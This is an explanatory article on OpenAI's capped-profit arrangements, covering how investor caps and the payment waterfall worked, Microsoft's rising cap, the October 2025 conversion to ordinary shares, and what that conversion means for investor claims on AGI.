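# OpenAI's Profit Caps and What Their Removal Means for Investor Claims on AGI

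## OpenAI's nonprofit, its investors and the two kinds of ownership right

A charity controls OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The charity dates from 2015 and set up the business in 2019 to raise money that donors could not supply. For the next six years, each investor held a capped claim, a right to a share of profits that ended once the investor had received an agreed total. Anything left over belonged to the charity. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced those claims with ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns.

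At most companies a limit like that would hardly matter, since few investments return a hundred times the money. It could matter at OpenAI because of what the company wants to build. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns paid work and leaves aside whether a machine thinks or understands. A company that owned such systems and kept even a modest share of what they earned could plausibly make more than any limit its investors had agreed to. The question of who gets that money and who decides what the systems do goes back to OpenAI's founding.

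### A charity that needed investors

OpenAI (2015) announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that aimed to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. Its backers, who included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed a total of $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

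That expectation rested on the founders' view that progress in AI would come mostly from the ideas of top researchers and that big computing clusters mattered less, according to OpenAI's (2024) account of its own history. They changed their minds when the best systems turned out to need more and more computing power, which the charity could not afford. Over the years it received $137 million in cash donations, plus credits and discounts from cloud computing companies. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than seventy times the cash its donors gave.

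So in March 2019 the charity created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which it controlled. OpenAI (2019) said it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while still serving its mission. The new business could offer investors a return and employees something close to startup equity. In 2019 it raised a little over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

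Investors signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's obligation to its Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their stake. Under the Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project had compatible values and came close to building AGI first. In 2019 the company said it would merge with such a project even if investors then received nothing.

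### Shares, valuations and duties

An ordinary share, called common stock in the US, is a unit of ownership in a company. Holders normally elect the board of directors, vote on mergers and gain or lose as the share price moves, according to AccountingCoach's *Definition of Common Stock*. They are also paid last if the company dissolves. An ordinary share differs from a capped claim mainly because there is no agreed limit on the total it can pay.

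A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. If the company is not publicly traded, the price usually comes from its latest sale of new shares, so a few buyers of a small stake can set the valuation of the whole company. When board chair Taylor (2025) announced OpenAI's conversion in *Built to benefit everyone*, he put the charity's stake at about $130 billion, which implied a valuation of roughly $500 billion for the company. By March 2026, a new funding round had valued it at $852 billion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026) reported.

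Dilution is the reduction in existing owners' fractions of a company when it issues new shares. As of December 2026, OpenAI wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). If it raises the full amount, the buyers will own about 1.6 percent of the company, and an existing 10 percent stake will fall to about 9.8 percent. Dilution doesn't necessarily make existing owners poorer, because the company receives the money the buyers paid. But repeated fundraising can substantially reduce an early holder's fraction over the years.

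A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. Directors of a charity owe theirs to its charitable purpose. Critics of OpenAI's restructuring relied heavily on this duty. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that the founders chose a nonprofit precisely because it came with a legally enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. By contrast, directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, the state whose law governs OpenAI's business, may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so makes money for shareholders, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

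A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding document. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and that public purpose. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, called OpenAI Group, since the conversion, and it has the same mission as the charity.

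It is unclear how strictly the balancing duty binds directors. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling on it, which came only on 29 July 2026. A privately held public benefit corporation raised needed cash from two existing investors, on terms that would increase their holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation have the balancing duty instead, and dismissed the case. Under the statute, directors meet that duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision and do not make a decision that no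 person of sound judgment would approve.

A board could use this wide discretion to turn down profitable work for the public's sake or to side with large investors, and in this first case the winners included the investors who stood to take over the company. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can, and at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation that holding would be worth about $17 billion. Once a company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough.

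### Money and control

Ordinary shares usually combine two kinds of right that a company can also grant separately. An economic claim is a right to money from the company. A control right, such as a vote, a veto or the power to appoint directors, is a right to decide what the company does.

Suppose a company makes $50 million a year in profit. An investor has a right to a tenth of that profit but no vote, and the founder appoints the board but has no right to any profit. If the founder's directors decide to give away the company's main product and the profits vanish, the investor loses $5 million a year without having had a say in the decision, while the founder loses nothing.

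When the two rights are separated, the investor wants profit but cannot order anyone to pursue it, while the founder, who can pursue almost anything, has no financial reason to prefer profit. The investor still has some bargaining power outside the contract. If the company needs another $100 million next year and the investor is the most likely source, the founder will probably listen to the investor before giving anything away. This power can matter as much as a formal right, but it lasts only as long as the company needs the money.

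OpenAI has separated the two rights since 2019, though never as completely as in the example. Under the original partnership, the charity's board controlled the business, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about paying investors. The charity also had an economic claim, to all returns above the caps.

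The charity is now called the OpenAI Foundation. It owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares, but according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. The other shareholders, including Microsoft, therefore have ordinary shares without the usual say in who sits on the board.

On paper, the conversion enlarged investors' economic claims but did not change who had control. Investors gained no power to appoint anyone, but the directors must now consider their interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation must. Ten months before the conversion, OpenAI had complained that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

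### From 2015 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a charity, with $1 billion in pledges |
| March 2019 | The charity sets up a for-profit business and offers investors capped claims |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces a further investment, which news reports put at $10 billion |
| October 2025 | The conversion replaces capped claims with ordinary shares in OpenAI Group |
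| March 2026 | A funding round values OpenAI Group at $852 billion |
| June 2026 | OpenAI files confidential paperwork for a stock market listing |
| December 2026 | OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation and plans to list in the first half of 2027 |

The listing has been delayed more than once. OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), a short notice from June, disclosed that the company had sent a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator. It added that OpenAI had not settled on a date and that some of its plans would likely be easier to carry out as a private company. Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) reports that in August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. The current plan dates from the start of December.

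Raising private money has become harder too. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but it cut both figures when too few investors came forward. It had secured about $11 billion by the start of December, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. One reason for the difficulty is that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, listed in November at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion first expected. Another is OpenAI's spending, which contributed to an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter. Two investors told the newspaper that OpenAI may have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves.

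OpenAI replies that it is growing very quickly. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Even so, $1.25 trillion is about 36 times its 2026 revenue, and the company loses money, so anyone who buys at that price is paying for future profits. Some buyers may expect only a very large software company. Others are presumably betting partly on AGI, and since October 2025 no cap has limited what they would collect if that bet paid off.

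What do investors now stand to gain from AGI? And can they steer how OpenAI uses it?

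## How a capped claim worked

Before October 2025, an investor in OpenAI held something closer to a contract than to an ownership stake. When US and European regulators were examining whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harmed competition, Microsoft argued that it owned no part of OpenAI and only had an agreement to receive capped profits, according to Semafor. Microsoft had an interest in describing the arrangement this way to regulators, and in 2019 OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, had described Microsoft as owning a "significant but not majority" stake, according to Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). Still, Microsoft's description fits the design fairly well, since a capped claim ended once OpenAI had paid the agreed total.

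### What investors and employees signed

In March 2019 OpenAI called its new business a "capped-profit" company. Legally it was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work in return for part of the proceeds. OpenAI's charity was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

The Charter legally took priority over investors' financial stakes, as Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a second letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI had written this priority into the business's operating agreement, so that the business's duties matched the charity's. The charity's board fully controlled the business, and the two attorneys general could hold the board to its charitable purpose. Investors had agreed in advance that the board could put the Charter first, even if they lost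 money as a result.

OpenAI negotiated each partner's cap separately, before the partner joined. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, which OpenAI called "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It expected lower multiples in later rounds, as progress made the investment less risky. Microsoft invested four months after the announcement and was not part of the first round. OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was.

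OpenAI was firmer about its mission than about the caps. It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally". It only hoped that its structure, which included the caps, would work until the mission was complete, and it said it might update that structure as the world changed.

### The formula

Each holder received the smaller of two amounts:

*payment to holder = min(share of distributed profit, cap multiple × sum invested)*

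If an investor's cumulative share of profit exceeded the cap, the nonprofit received the difference. An investor who put in $10 million at a cap multiple of 100x could collect at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used on the day of the announcement. The table shows the outcome when the investor's cumulative share is less than the cap, equal to it, and five times as large.

| Investor's share of distributed profit | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Multiple earned |
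|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | nothing | 50x |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | 100x |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | 100x |

Up to $1 billion, the investor receives the same amount as an ordinary shareholder with the same share of profit. In the last row, an ordinary shareholder would also receive the $4 billion above the cap.

The cap counted only money distributed to the holder, so a rise in OpenAI's valuation did not count toward it. But the cap did limit how much the claim itself could be worth. A buyer would have had no reason to pay more than $1 billion for a right to receive at most $1 billion at some unknown date, however valuable OpenAI became.

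### The order of payment

The holder's share of profit, which the formula takes as an input, depended on who else had to be paid first. In this kind of arrangement, which investors call a waterfall, profits go to the first group until it has received a set amount, and then to the next. The only rule about payment order in OpenAI's 2019 announcement was that the charity got whatever was left at the end. The details come from journalists who saw documents in January 2023, when Microsoft was about to invest another $10 billion.

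Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, gave the fullest account:

1. OpenAI's first investors get back the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75 percent of profits until it has recovered the $13 billion it has invested.
3. Microsoft's share drops to 49 percent, until it has made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and OpenAI's employees take another 49 percent, until they have received about $150 billion.
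4. Once the holders reach their caps, their shares of profit go to the charity.

While Microsoft takes 49 percent and the other holders together take another 49 percent, the remaining 2 percent would go to the charity, according to Fortune (2023), which drew on Semafor's reporting.

The reports differ on some details. A Fortune (2023) newsletter from two weeks before Kahn's article said that "first close partners" would be paid first, but Fortune could not establish whether these were OpenAI's earliest investors (Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman) or some later group. The newsletter said the $150 billion limit applied to venture capital firms that were buying employees' shares at the time, whereas Kahn said employees would share in it too. It also said Microsoft could make at most $92 billion. *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10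 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023) added that sum to the $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion. OpenAI declined to comment on the newsletter and Microsoft did not respond, so all of these figures are best treated as approximate.

Even so, they show how much others would collect before most of the profits went to the charity. If we leave aside the first investors, whose capital was small, Microsoft would recover its $13 billion once OpenAI had paid out about $17 billion in profits. It would reach its cap after OpenAI had paid out another $188 billion. By then the charity would have received only around $4 billion. It would next take over Microsoft's 49 percent share. After total payouts of about $320 billion, the other holders would also reach their cap, and all later profits would go to the charity. This was a distant prospect, since Microsoft's investment valued the company at about $29 billion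 at the time.

Kahn estimated that OpenAI would take about a decade to pay off Microsoft if it made a profit of $350 million in 2024 and doubled it every year, a scenario he considered hugely optimistic. As he put it, "OpenAI is lending the company to Microsoft", for a period that depends on how fast OpenAI can make money. AGI might shorten that period to a few years. OpenAI kept losing money, and the waterfall presumably never paid anyone before the conversion abolished it.

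### A claim with no due date

A capped claim was a share of whatever OpenAI distributed, and OpenAI could decide to distribute nothing. Unlike a lender, who can go to court when a borrower misses a payment, the holder of a capped claim had no payment date to enforce.

Employees' stakes were in a separate Delaware company. The first page of its April 2023 agreement, Aestas, LLC (2023), warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one. It could spend all the cash it received, including cash from OpenAI's operating business, on research and related expenses without owing its members anything.

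Members also needed the company's consent to transfer any part of their stake. Some of the restrictions had an ordinary legal purpose, such as a ban on transfers that would take the number of holders above 2,000, a threshold in US securities law. Others simply gave the company control over transfers. Employees could sell units in tender offers, in which buyers offer to purchase from many holders at once. The manager of Aestas decided when these took place, how many units people could sell, at what price, and who could buy or sell.

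That manager was OpenAI GP, a company the charity wholly owned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also ran OpenAI. He signed the agreement for the manager and also for the members, because the manager held a power of attorney for them.

People who left OpenAI had an even weaker position. The company could require them to withdraw as members, after which they kept their vested units but could not vote or see the company's books. Once a year they could pay an accountant to check whether they had received every payment due to them, but the accountant could only tell them yes or no. They lost all their units if they did not sign a general release of legal claims against the company within 60 days of leaving.

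The company could also buy out a departed employee at any time for the fair market value of the units. A former employee who held on because they expected AGI to make the units worth many times their current price could therefore be forced to sell before that happened.

Delay also reduced investors' annual returns, because the cap multiple did not depend on how long they waited. If $10 million becomes $1 billion, a 100x return, in 10 years, the annual return is about 58 percent. Over 20 years it is about 26 percent, and over 50 years it is less than 10 percent. While a claim is far below its cap, the holder may welcome OpenAI reinvesting its profits, since a bigger company is more likely to reach the cap eventually. A holder close to the cap gains almost nothing from further growth and waits longer for the money. The escalator that OpenAI later added, which raised the caps every year, would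 have offset some of the loss from delay.

Investors could wait a very long time for a return under OpenAI's plan. In 2019, OpenAI said it was focusing exclusively on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to produce a return only once it had created safe AGI.

Only directors without stakes could vote on payouts. In March 2019 the charity's board had eight members, three of them OpenAI employees, and the limit on stakes meant that at least five directors had to have none.

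The voting rule covered the obvious conflict of interest, but it isn't clear whether it would have applied in some other cases. Hoffman was a director, and his charitable foundation, one of the first investors, would gain from a payout, although he would not gain personally. Microsoft had the right to a seat on the charity's board, though Brockman told Kahn that it had not used that right by July 2019. An executive in that seat would probably have owned Microsoft shares but no direct stake in OpenAI.

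Directors without stakes had no personal reason to pay investors, but they had one on the charity's behalf, because apart from its reported 2 percent, the charity could receive money from the business only after the holders ahead of it had collected theirs. A board that wanted cash for hospitals or schools would therefore have had to pay investors first, while one that thought the best use of profits was more research on safe AGI could spend the money inside the business and pay nobody. OpenAI's continuing need for funds probably protected investors better, because a company that never paid its early backers would have had trouble finding new ones.

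The venture capital firms in the waterfall had little beyond their capped claim on profits. Fortune (2023) reported that they had no seats on the charity's board and were surprised when it dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023.

### Why OpenAI wanted a cap

OpenAI took investors' money to pay for computing, and Microsoft's $1 billion was not enough. In October 2019, a few months after that deal, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*).

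An ordinary company could also have raised that money. OpenAI justified the cap by arguing that success would produce far more value than it needed to offer investors. It wrote that if it built AGI, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to its investors and staff. It wanted most of this value, "monetary or otherwise", to benefit everyone, and called the cap an important first step. It told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap.

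Under the reported 2023 terms, all holders together could collect about $255 billion, counting Microsoft's original investment. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion in profits, the charity would receive nearly three quarters of it. Out of $10 trillion, it would receive about 97 percent. With ordinary shares, the charity's fraction would be the same whatever the total. The cap therefore helped the charity mainly if profits were extremely large, and gave it very little if OpenAI became merely a successful software company.

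Altman put the reason more bluntly in a remark that Not For Private Gain dates to 2020. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In physics, a light cone is everything that a signal sent from here and now could ever reach, so he meant, roughly, all the wealth that humanity or its machines will ever be able to create.

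At a public interview in the spring of 2019, OpenAI's chief executive said that the company had never made any revenue, had no current plans to make any and had no idea how it might one day do so. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to earn them a return. Merchant recounts the interview in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

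Whether the new structure was reasonable depends on how likely one thought AGI was. Irpan (2020), a machine learning researcher, defended it in the blog post *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. He argued that for people who believed AGI might plausibly arrive soon, it made sense to seek more money for hardware and talent and to give investors a reason to provide it, since OpenAI would otherwise lose its influence over the field. He saw the cap and the charity's board as attempts to reduce the risk of losing the original mission along the way. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy will see only a charity that started taking investors' money.

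### Was 100x too high to matter?

In 2019, many people initially thought a cap of 100 times the investment was hardly a limit. TechCrunch reported concern that the new company was "limited" in name only and suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. Vice called the caps "extremely modest" and complained that OpenAI now existed in part to enrich venture capitalists.

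OpenAI replied that the first investors were taking an enormous risk. Suppose an investor expected OpenAI either to pay out the full cap or to return nothing. To break even on average, the investor would need a 1 percent chance of success at 100x, 5 percent at 20x, and 10 percent at 10x. Money that may be locked up for decades should do much better than break even, so the chances would have to be higher. To triple the money on average, the investor would need a 3 percent chance of success at 100x and a 30 percent chance at 10x.

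In early 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees, no product and, by its chief executive's account, no idea how to make money. A hopeful investor might have thought a 3 percent chance of success about right, but most would have found 30 percent absurd. Later investors accepted much lower multiples, but OpenAI had much more to show them by then, so this is weak evidence that 10x would have been enough at the start. The first investors may well have settled for 50x, though only the people who negotiated the deal could know.

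The critics also put too much weight on the multiple. The amount left for the charity depends on the total that holders can collect, which can be modest even at a high multiple if the original investment was small. At 100x, the roughly $100 million from the first round entitled those investors to about $10 billion together. By Kahn's figure, Apple was making about $100 billion a year in early 2023, so $10 billion was roughly five weeks of its profits. A very successful technology company could pay that without building AGI.

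TechCrunch also objected that OpenAI, which had wanted to be free of any need for financial return, would now make decisions with that need in mind. A lower cap, such as 10x, would not have resolved this, because an investor whose returns are still below the cap wants profit as much as any shareholder does.

The amount of money OpenAI later raised threatened the charity's share more than the 100x cap on first-round returns did. According to 2023 reports, Microsoft could collect a total of $105 billion on the $13 billion it invested. That is only about 8x, but it is roughly ten times what the whole first round could collect at 100x.

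## How the caps loosened between 2019 and 2025

As OpenAI had expected in 2019, later investors were capped at lower multiples than the first investors. But in 2023 OpenAI agreed that Microsoft's cap would rise by 20 percent a year.

The details came out mostly because Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late and that it did not rule on the merits. But by then the lawyers had put years of contracts and internal memos before the court.

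### Lower multiples on larger sums

Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. That was true for Microsoft, at least. The January 2026 ruling *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw) lists what Microsoft paid in each of its three main investments and the most it could collect in return. The table adds the first round for comparison.

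| Investment | Sum invested | Most the holder could collect | Cap multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2019 | about $100 million | about $10 billion | 100x |
| Microsoft, July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20x |
| Microsoft, March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6x |
| Microsoft, January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising from 2025 | 6x, rising from 2025 |

OpenAI announced the 100x cap in March 2019 and agreed to a 20x cap with Microsoft four months later. OpenAI almost certainly hadn't become five times safer as an investment in that time, but Microsoft also became its exclusive cloud computing supplier and got a one-year exclusive license to commercialize one of its models. An investor who expects to profit in those ways can accept a lower cap, so the multiples are only a rough guide to how risky each deal looked at the time.

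The multiple stopped falling with the January 2023 deal. ChatGPT had come out about two months earlier, and OpenAI was a much safer investment than it had been in 2021. By the logic of the 2019 announcement, Microsoft should have received less than 6x. Instead it got 6x plus the yearly increase, perhaps because few other companies could offer both $10 billion and the supercomputers OpenAI needed.

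### The target redemption amount

Microsoft's three maximums add up to $92 billion, a figure that also appears in a memo Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to its board in January 2023. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the memo at the trial in May 2026. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the $92 billion was Microsoft's "target redemption amount", the total return at which OpenAI would have paid off Microsoft's claim.

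Under the contracts, $92 billion was a ceiling on Microsoft's return, although Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) presented it as Microsoft's goal and GeekWire called it a projection. Microsoft may well have hoped to collect that much.

The ruling also suggests that the $105 billion total Kahn reported in 2023 was too high. The judge described the maximums as amounts Microsoft could redeem, which would normally include the return of its own money. If so, Microsoft could have collected $92 billion in all, about 7.1 times its investment, and $79 billion of that would have been profit.

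Other holders had target redemption amounts too. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that these amounts totaled $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. The charity's was $6.08 billion, 100 times the $60.8 million stated value of the intellectual property it contributed. First-round investors had the same multiple. The $6.08 billion was 2.2 percent of the total, which probably explains why journalists reported the charity as receiving 2 percent of profits while Microsoft and the others were still collecting.

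Schizer considered this a poor deal for the charity. Microsoft's target was about 15 times as large as the charity's, and he asked whether its contribution was also 15 times more important. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the deals were unfair to the charity and said some of his opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them, according to Local News Matters.

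Schizer's ratio leaves out the charity's most valuable right, which was to everything after the first $275 billion. But the stated value of $60.8 million looks low. The charity had moved substantially all of its intellectual property and its entire staff into the business, and the stated value was less than half of the $137 million in cash that donors had given it. Even if OpenAI had paid out $200 billion in total, the charity would have received only about $4 billion.

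The ruling's figure for the overall cap in 2019 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. An OpenAI representative testified that the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the judge gave this as the cap for 2019. The known claims from that year come to about $36 billion: $10 billion for the first round, $20 billion for Microsoft and $6 billion for the charity. Microsoft's next two deals added $72 billion. If the total was above $250 billion in 2019, it should have passed $320 billion by 2023, yet Schizer put it at $275 billion.

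OpenAI may have set aside most of the 2019 total for future employees and investors, or the witness may have meant a later year. If the judge's date is right, OpenAI had already planned for others to collect a quarter of a trillion dollars before the charity received the rest, and the 100x cap that critics argued about in 2019 was a small part of the problem.

### A cap that grows by 20 percent a year

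News reports in 2023 described a rule that would raise the caps by 20 percent a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce the rule, but a footnote in the Microsoft memo confirmed it three years later. According to Luciano-Adams, Microsoft's $92 billion cap would rise with inflation and by an additional 20 percent a year from 2025, until OpenAI had paid it in full.

The judge described a narrower rule, in which only the $60 billion from the 2023 deal would rise, and she did not mention inflation. The difference is large after a few years. Without inflation, and if OpenAI pays nothing in the meantime, the broader version works out as:

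*target after n increases = $92 billion × 1.2ⁿ*

The table assumes that the first increase took effect in January 2025.

| Increases | Date of latest increase | If the whole $92 billion rises | If only the $60 billion rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| 1 | January 2025 | $110 billion | $104 billion |
| 4 | January 2028 | $191 billion | $156 billion |
| 10 | January 2034 | $570 billion | $404 billion |
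| 15 | January 2039 | $1.4 trillion | $956 billion |

Inflation would add a good deal more. At 3 percent a year, the $570 billion in the table would be about $765 billion.

Under either version, the multiple on the 2023 investment by OpenAI's largest investor starts at 6x and grows by a fifth every year the claim goes unpaid. It passes 12x in January 2028, and in January 2040 it overtakes the 100x that OpenAI gave its first investors for backing a laboratory with no product. In March 2019, Altman had sent Musk a draft announcement describing a company whose investors "are clear that they should never expect a profit".

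Microsoft had a reasonable motive for wanting a cap that rises over time, because under a fixed cap, the maximum annual return falls the longer the payout takes. With the escalator, Microsoft's maximum return on its $10 billion stays above 20 percent a year however long it waits.

For the charity, the escalator turned a fixed ceiling into something like a debt at 20 percent interest. The first year's interest on $92 billion would be about $18 billion. Under the reported order of payment, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $28 billion in profit within a year just to keep the amount it still owed Microsoft from growing. OpenAI is losing money and expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026.

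The comparison with debt is imperfect because Microsoft had no due date to enforce and could not have forced OpenAI into default. It is unclear whether the 20 percent applied to the whole target or only to the part OpenAI had not yet paid. The examples assume it applied only to the unpaid part, as loan interest does. This reading is more favorable to the charity.

Suppose OpenAI distributed $50 billion a year from 2031. Microsoft's 49 percent share would be about $25 billion a year. By then its target would be about $330 billion, and the next increase alone would add more than $50 billion. OpenAI would never pay off the target, so the charity would never take over Microsoft's share of the profits. The result is the same if only the $60 billion rises.

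Suppose OpenAI built AGI and distributed $500 billion a year from 2031. Microsoft would reach its cap during the second year, and its share of later profits would go to the charity. So the cap could still limit Microsoft's returns if OpenAI paid out early, before many increases had taken effect, or if OpenAI's profits grew much faster than 20 percent a year, but not if OpenAI became very profitable slowly.

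The escalator also made waiting expensive for OpenAI. Under fixed caps, the board could have reinvested profits for decades, and once the business was worth more than all the caps combined, further growth would have benefited the charity. The escalator meant that a year's delay helped the charity only if the business gained more in value than the investors' targets did. After four increases, Microsoft's target alone would have risen by at least $38 billion a year, if the escalator applied to all of it. A board that wanted to hold back a lucrative product until it was safe would have had to take these increases into account.

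### Nadella's defense

Molo said in court that the terms were "not bad" and that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in under four years. Nadella answered that he should also write down "zero" or "negative" as possible returns. He said Microsoft had spent significant capital beyond the $13 billion and had relied on a startup for AI technology it might have built itself. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams had to go without one.

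This is a good argument for a high multiple. If Microsoft expected its 2023 investment to return either the full 6x or nothing, it needed a 17 percent chance of success to break even on average and a 50 percent chance to triple its money. Many people would have thought 50 percent too optimistic for a company that had only just released its first hit product and would have to pay out $60 billion on this one investment. At the 2019 multiple of 20x, a 15 percent chance would have been enough to triple the money.

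The risk that OpenAI would fail is a weaker argument for the escalator, which raised Microsoft's claim by 20 percent a year on top of inflation. The increases were worth something only if OpenAI succeeded and paid late, so they compensated Microsoft for waiting. That rate is high for a claim that already started at six times the investment.

Microsoft had other ways to make money from the partnership. According to Piedmont Exedra, Nadella described payments for cloud services, a share of profits and a return on the investment itself as three sources of financial return. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, Quartz (2026) reported. That figure is before costs, and supplying the computing power cost a great deal. Still, Microsoft would have got something for its $13 billion even if the capped claim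 had returned zero. It is unclear whether any of the $9.5 billion would have counted toward the cap.

### Had anyone reached a cap by 2025?

Musk testified that a cap on investors' profits might be compatible with OpenAI's founding agreements, but "depends on how high the cap is". If the cap was "super high", he said, OpenAI was really a for-profit (Fortune, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was right that a cap nobody can reach doesn't limit profits. Whether OpenAI's caps were that high depends on how much the company could earn.

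Some people concluded from OpenAI's rising valuation that its first investors had already reached their profit cap. They reasoned that if the company was worth $3 billion in 2019 and $300 billion in 2025, those investors had made 100 times their money.

That calculation leaves out dilution. Say an investor paid $30 million for 1 percent of a $3 billion company, and later fundraising and share grants to employees cut the stake to 0.6 percent. At $300 billion the stake is worth $1.8 billion, or 60 times the investment.

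A bigger problem is that only distributed profits counted toward a cap, so a first-round investor with large unrealized gains in 2025 had presumably used none of it. Even selling the claim at a large profit would not have counted toward the cap, since the money came from the buyer.

No investor had reached a cap, but by the time of the conversion, the caps seriously limited what investors could expect to receive. The figure Taylor gave for the charity's stake implied that OpenAI was then worth about $500 billion. A valuation is what buyers think all future payouts are worth today, and the 2023 targets totaled $275 billion. Microsoft's new shares, about 27 percent of the company, were worth some $135 billion, while its old claim could have paid at most $110 billion at that point.

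The escalator had not kept up with OpenAI's growth either. The company's valuation rose from about $29 billion in January 2023 to $500 billion in October 2025, or roughly 180 percent a year. In February 2026, investors valued it at $730 billion before their new investment of $110 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). That was a 46 percent rise in the four months since the conversion, whereas the escalator would have added 20 percent in a full year.

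This is less conclusive than it looks, because no company nearly triples in value every year for long. Once growth fell below 20 percent, the targets would have started to catch up, and they could in principle have grown large enough to cover any amount of profit if OpenAI delayed payment long enough.

A valuation is also an average over very different futures. A 10 percent chance of payouts worth $5 trillion today and a 90 percent chance of nothing would justify a price of $500 billion. In that case, the caps would probably have mattered only in the one future in ten with payouts, where they would have decided who got trillions of dollars.

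### The caps that remain unknown

Microsoft's caps are now fairly clear, except for the cap on a further $750 million it invested in late 2024. The judge did not say what cap applied to that investment.

Much less is known about everyone else. Subtracting Microsoft's $92 billion and the charity's $6 billion from Schizer's total leaves about $177 billion, and the first round accounts for roughly $10 billion of that. The other $167 billion or so must have belonged to employees and later investors, which is close to the $150 billion that journalists reported in 2023. Neither the ruling nor the reports of the trial show how they divided it or what multiples they had. Those sources also give no caps for the other investors who bought in during 2024 and 2025.

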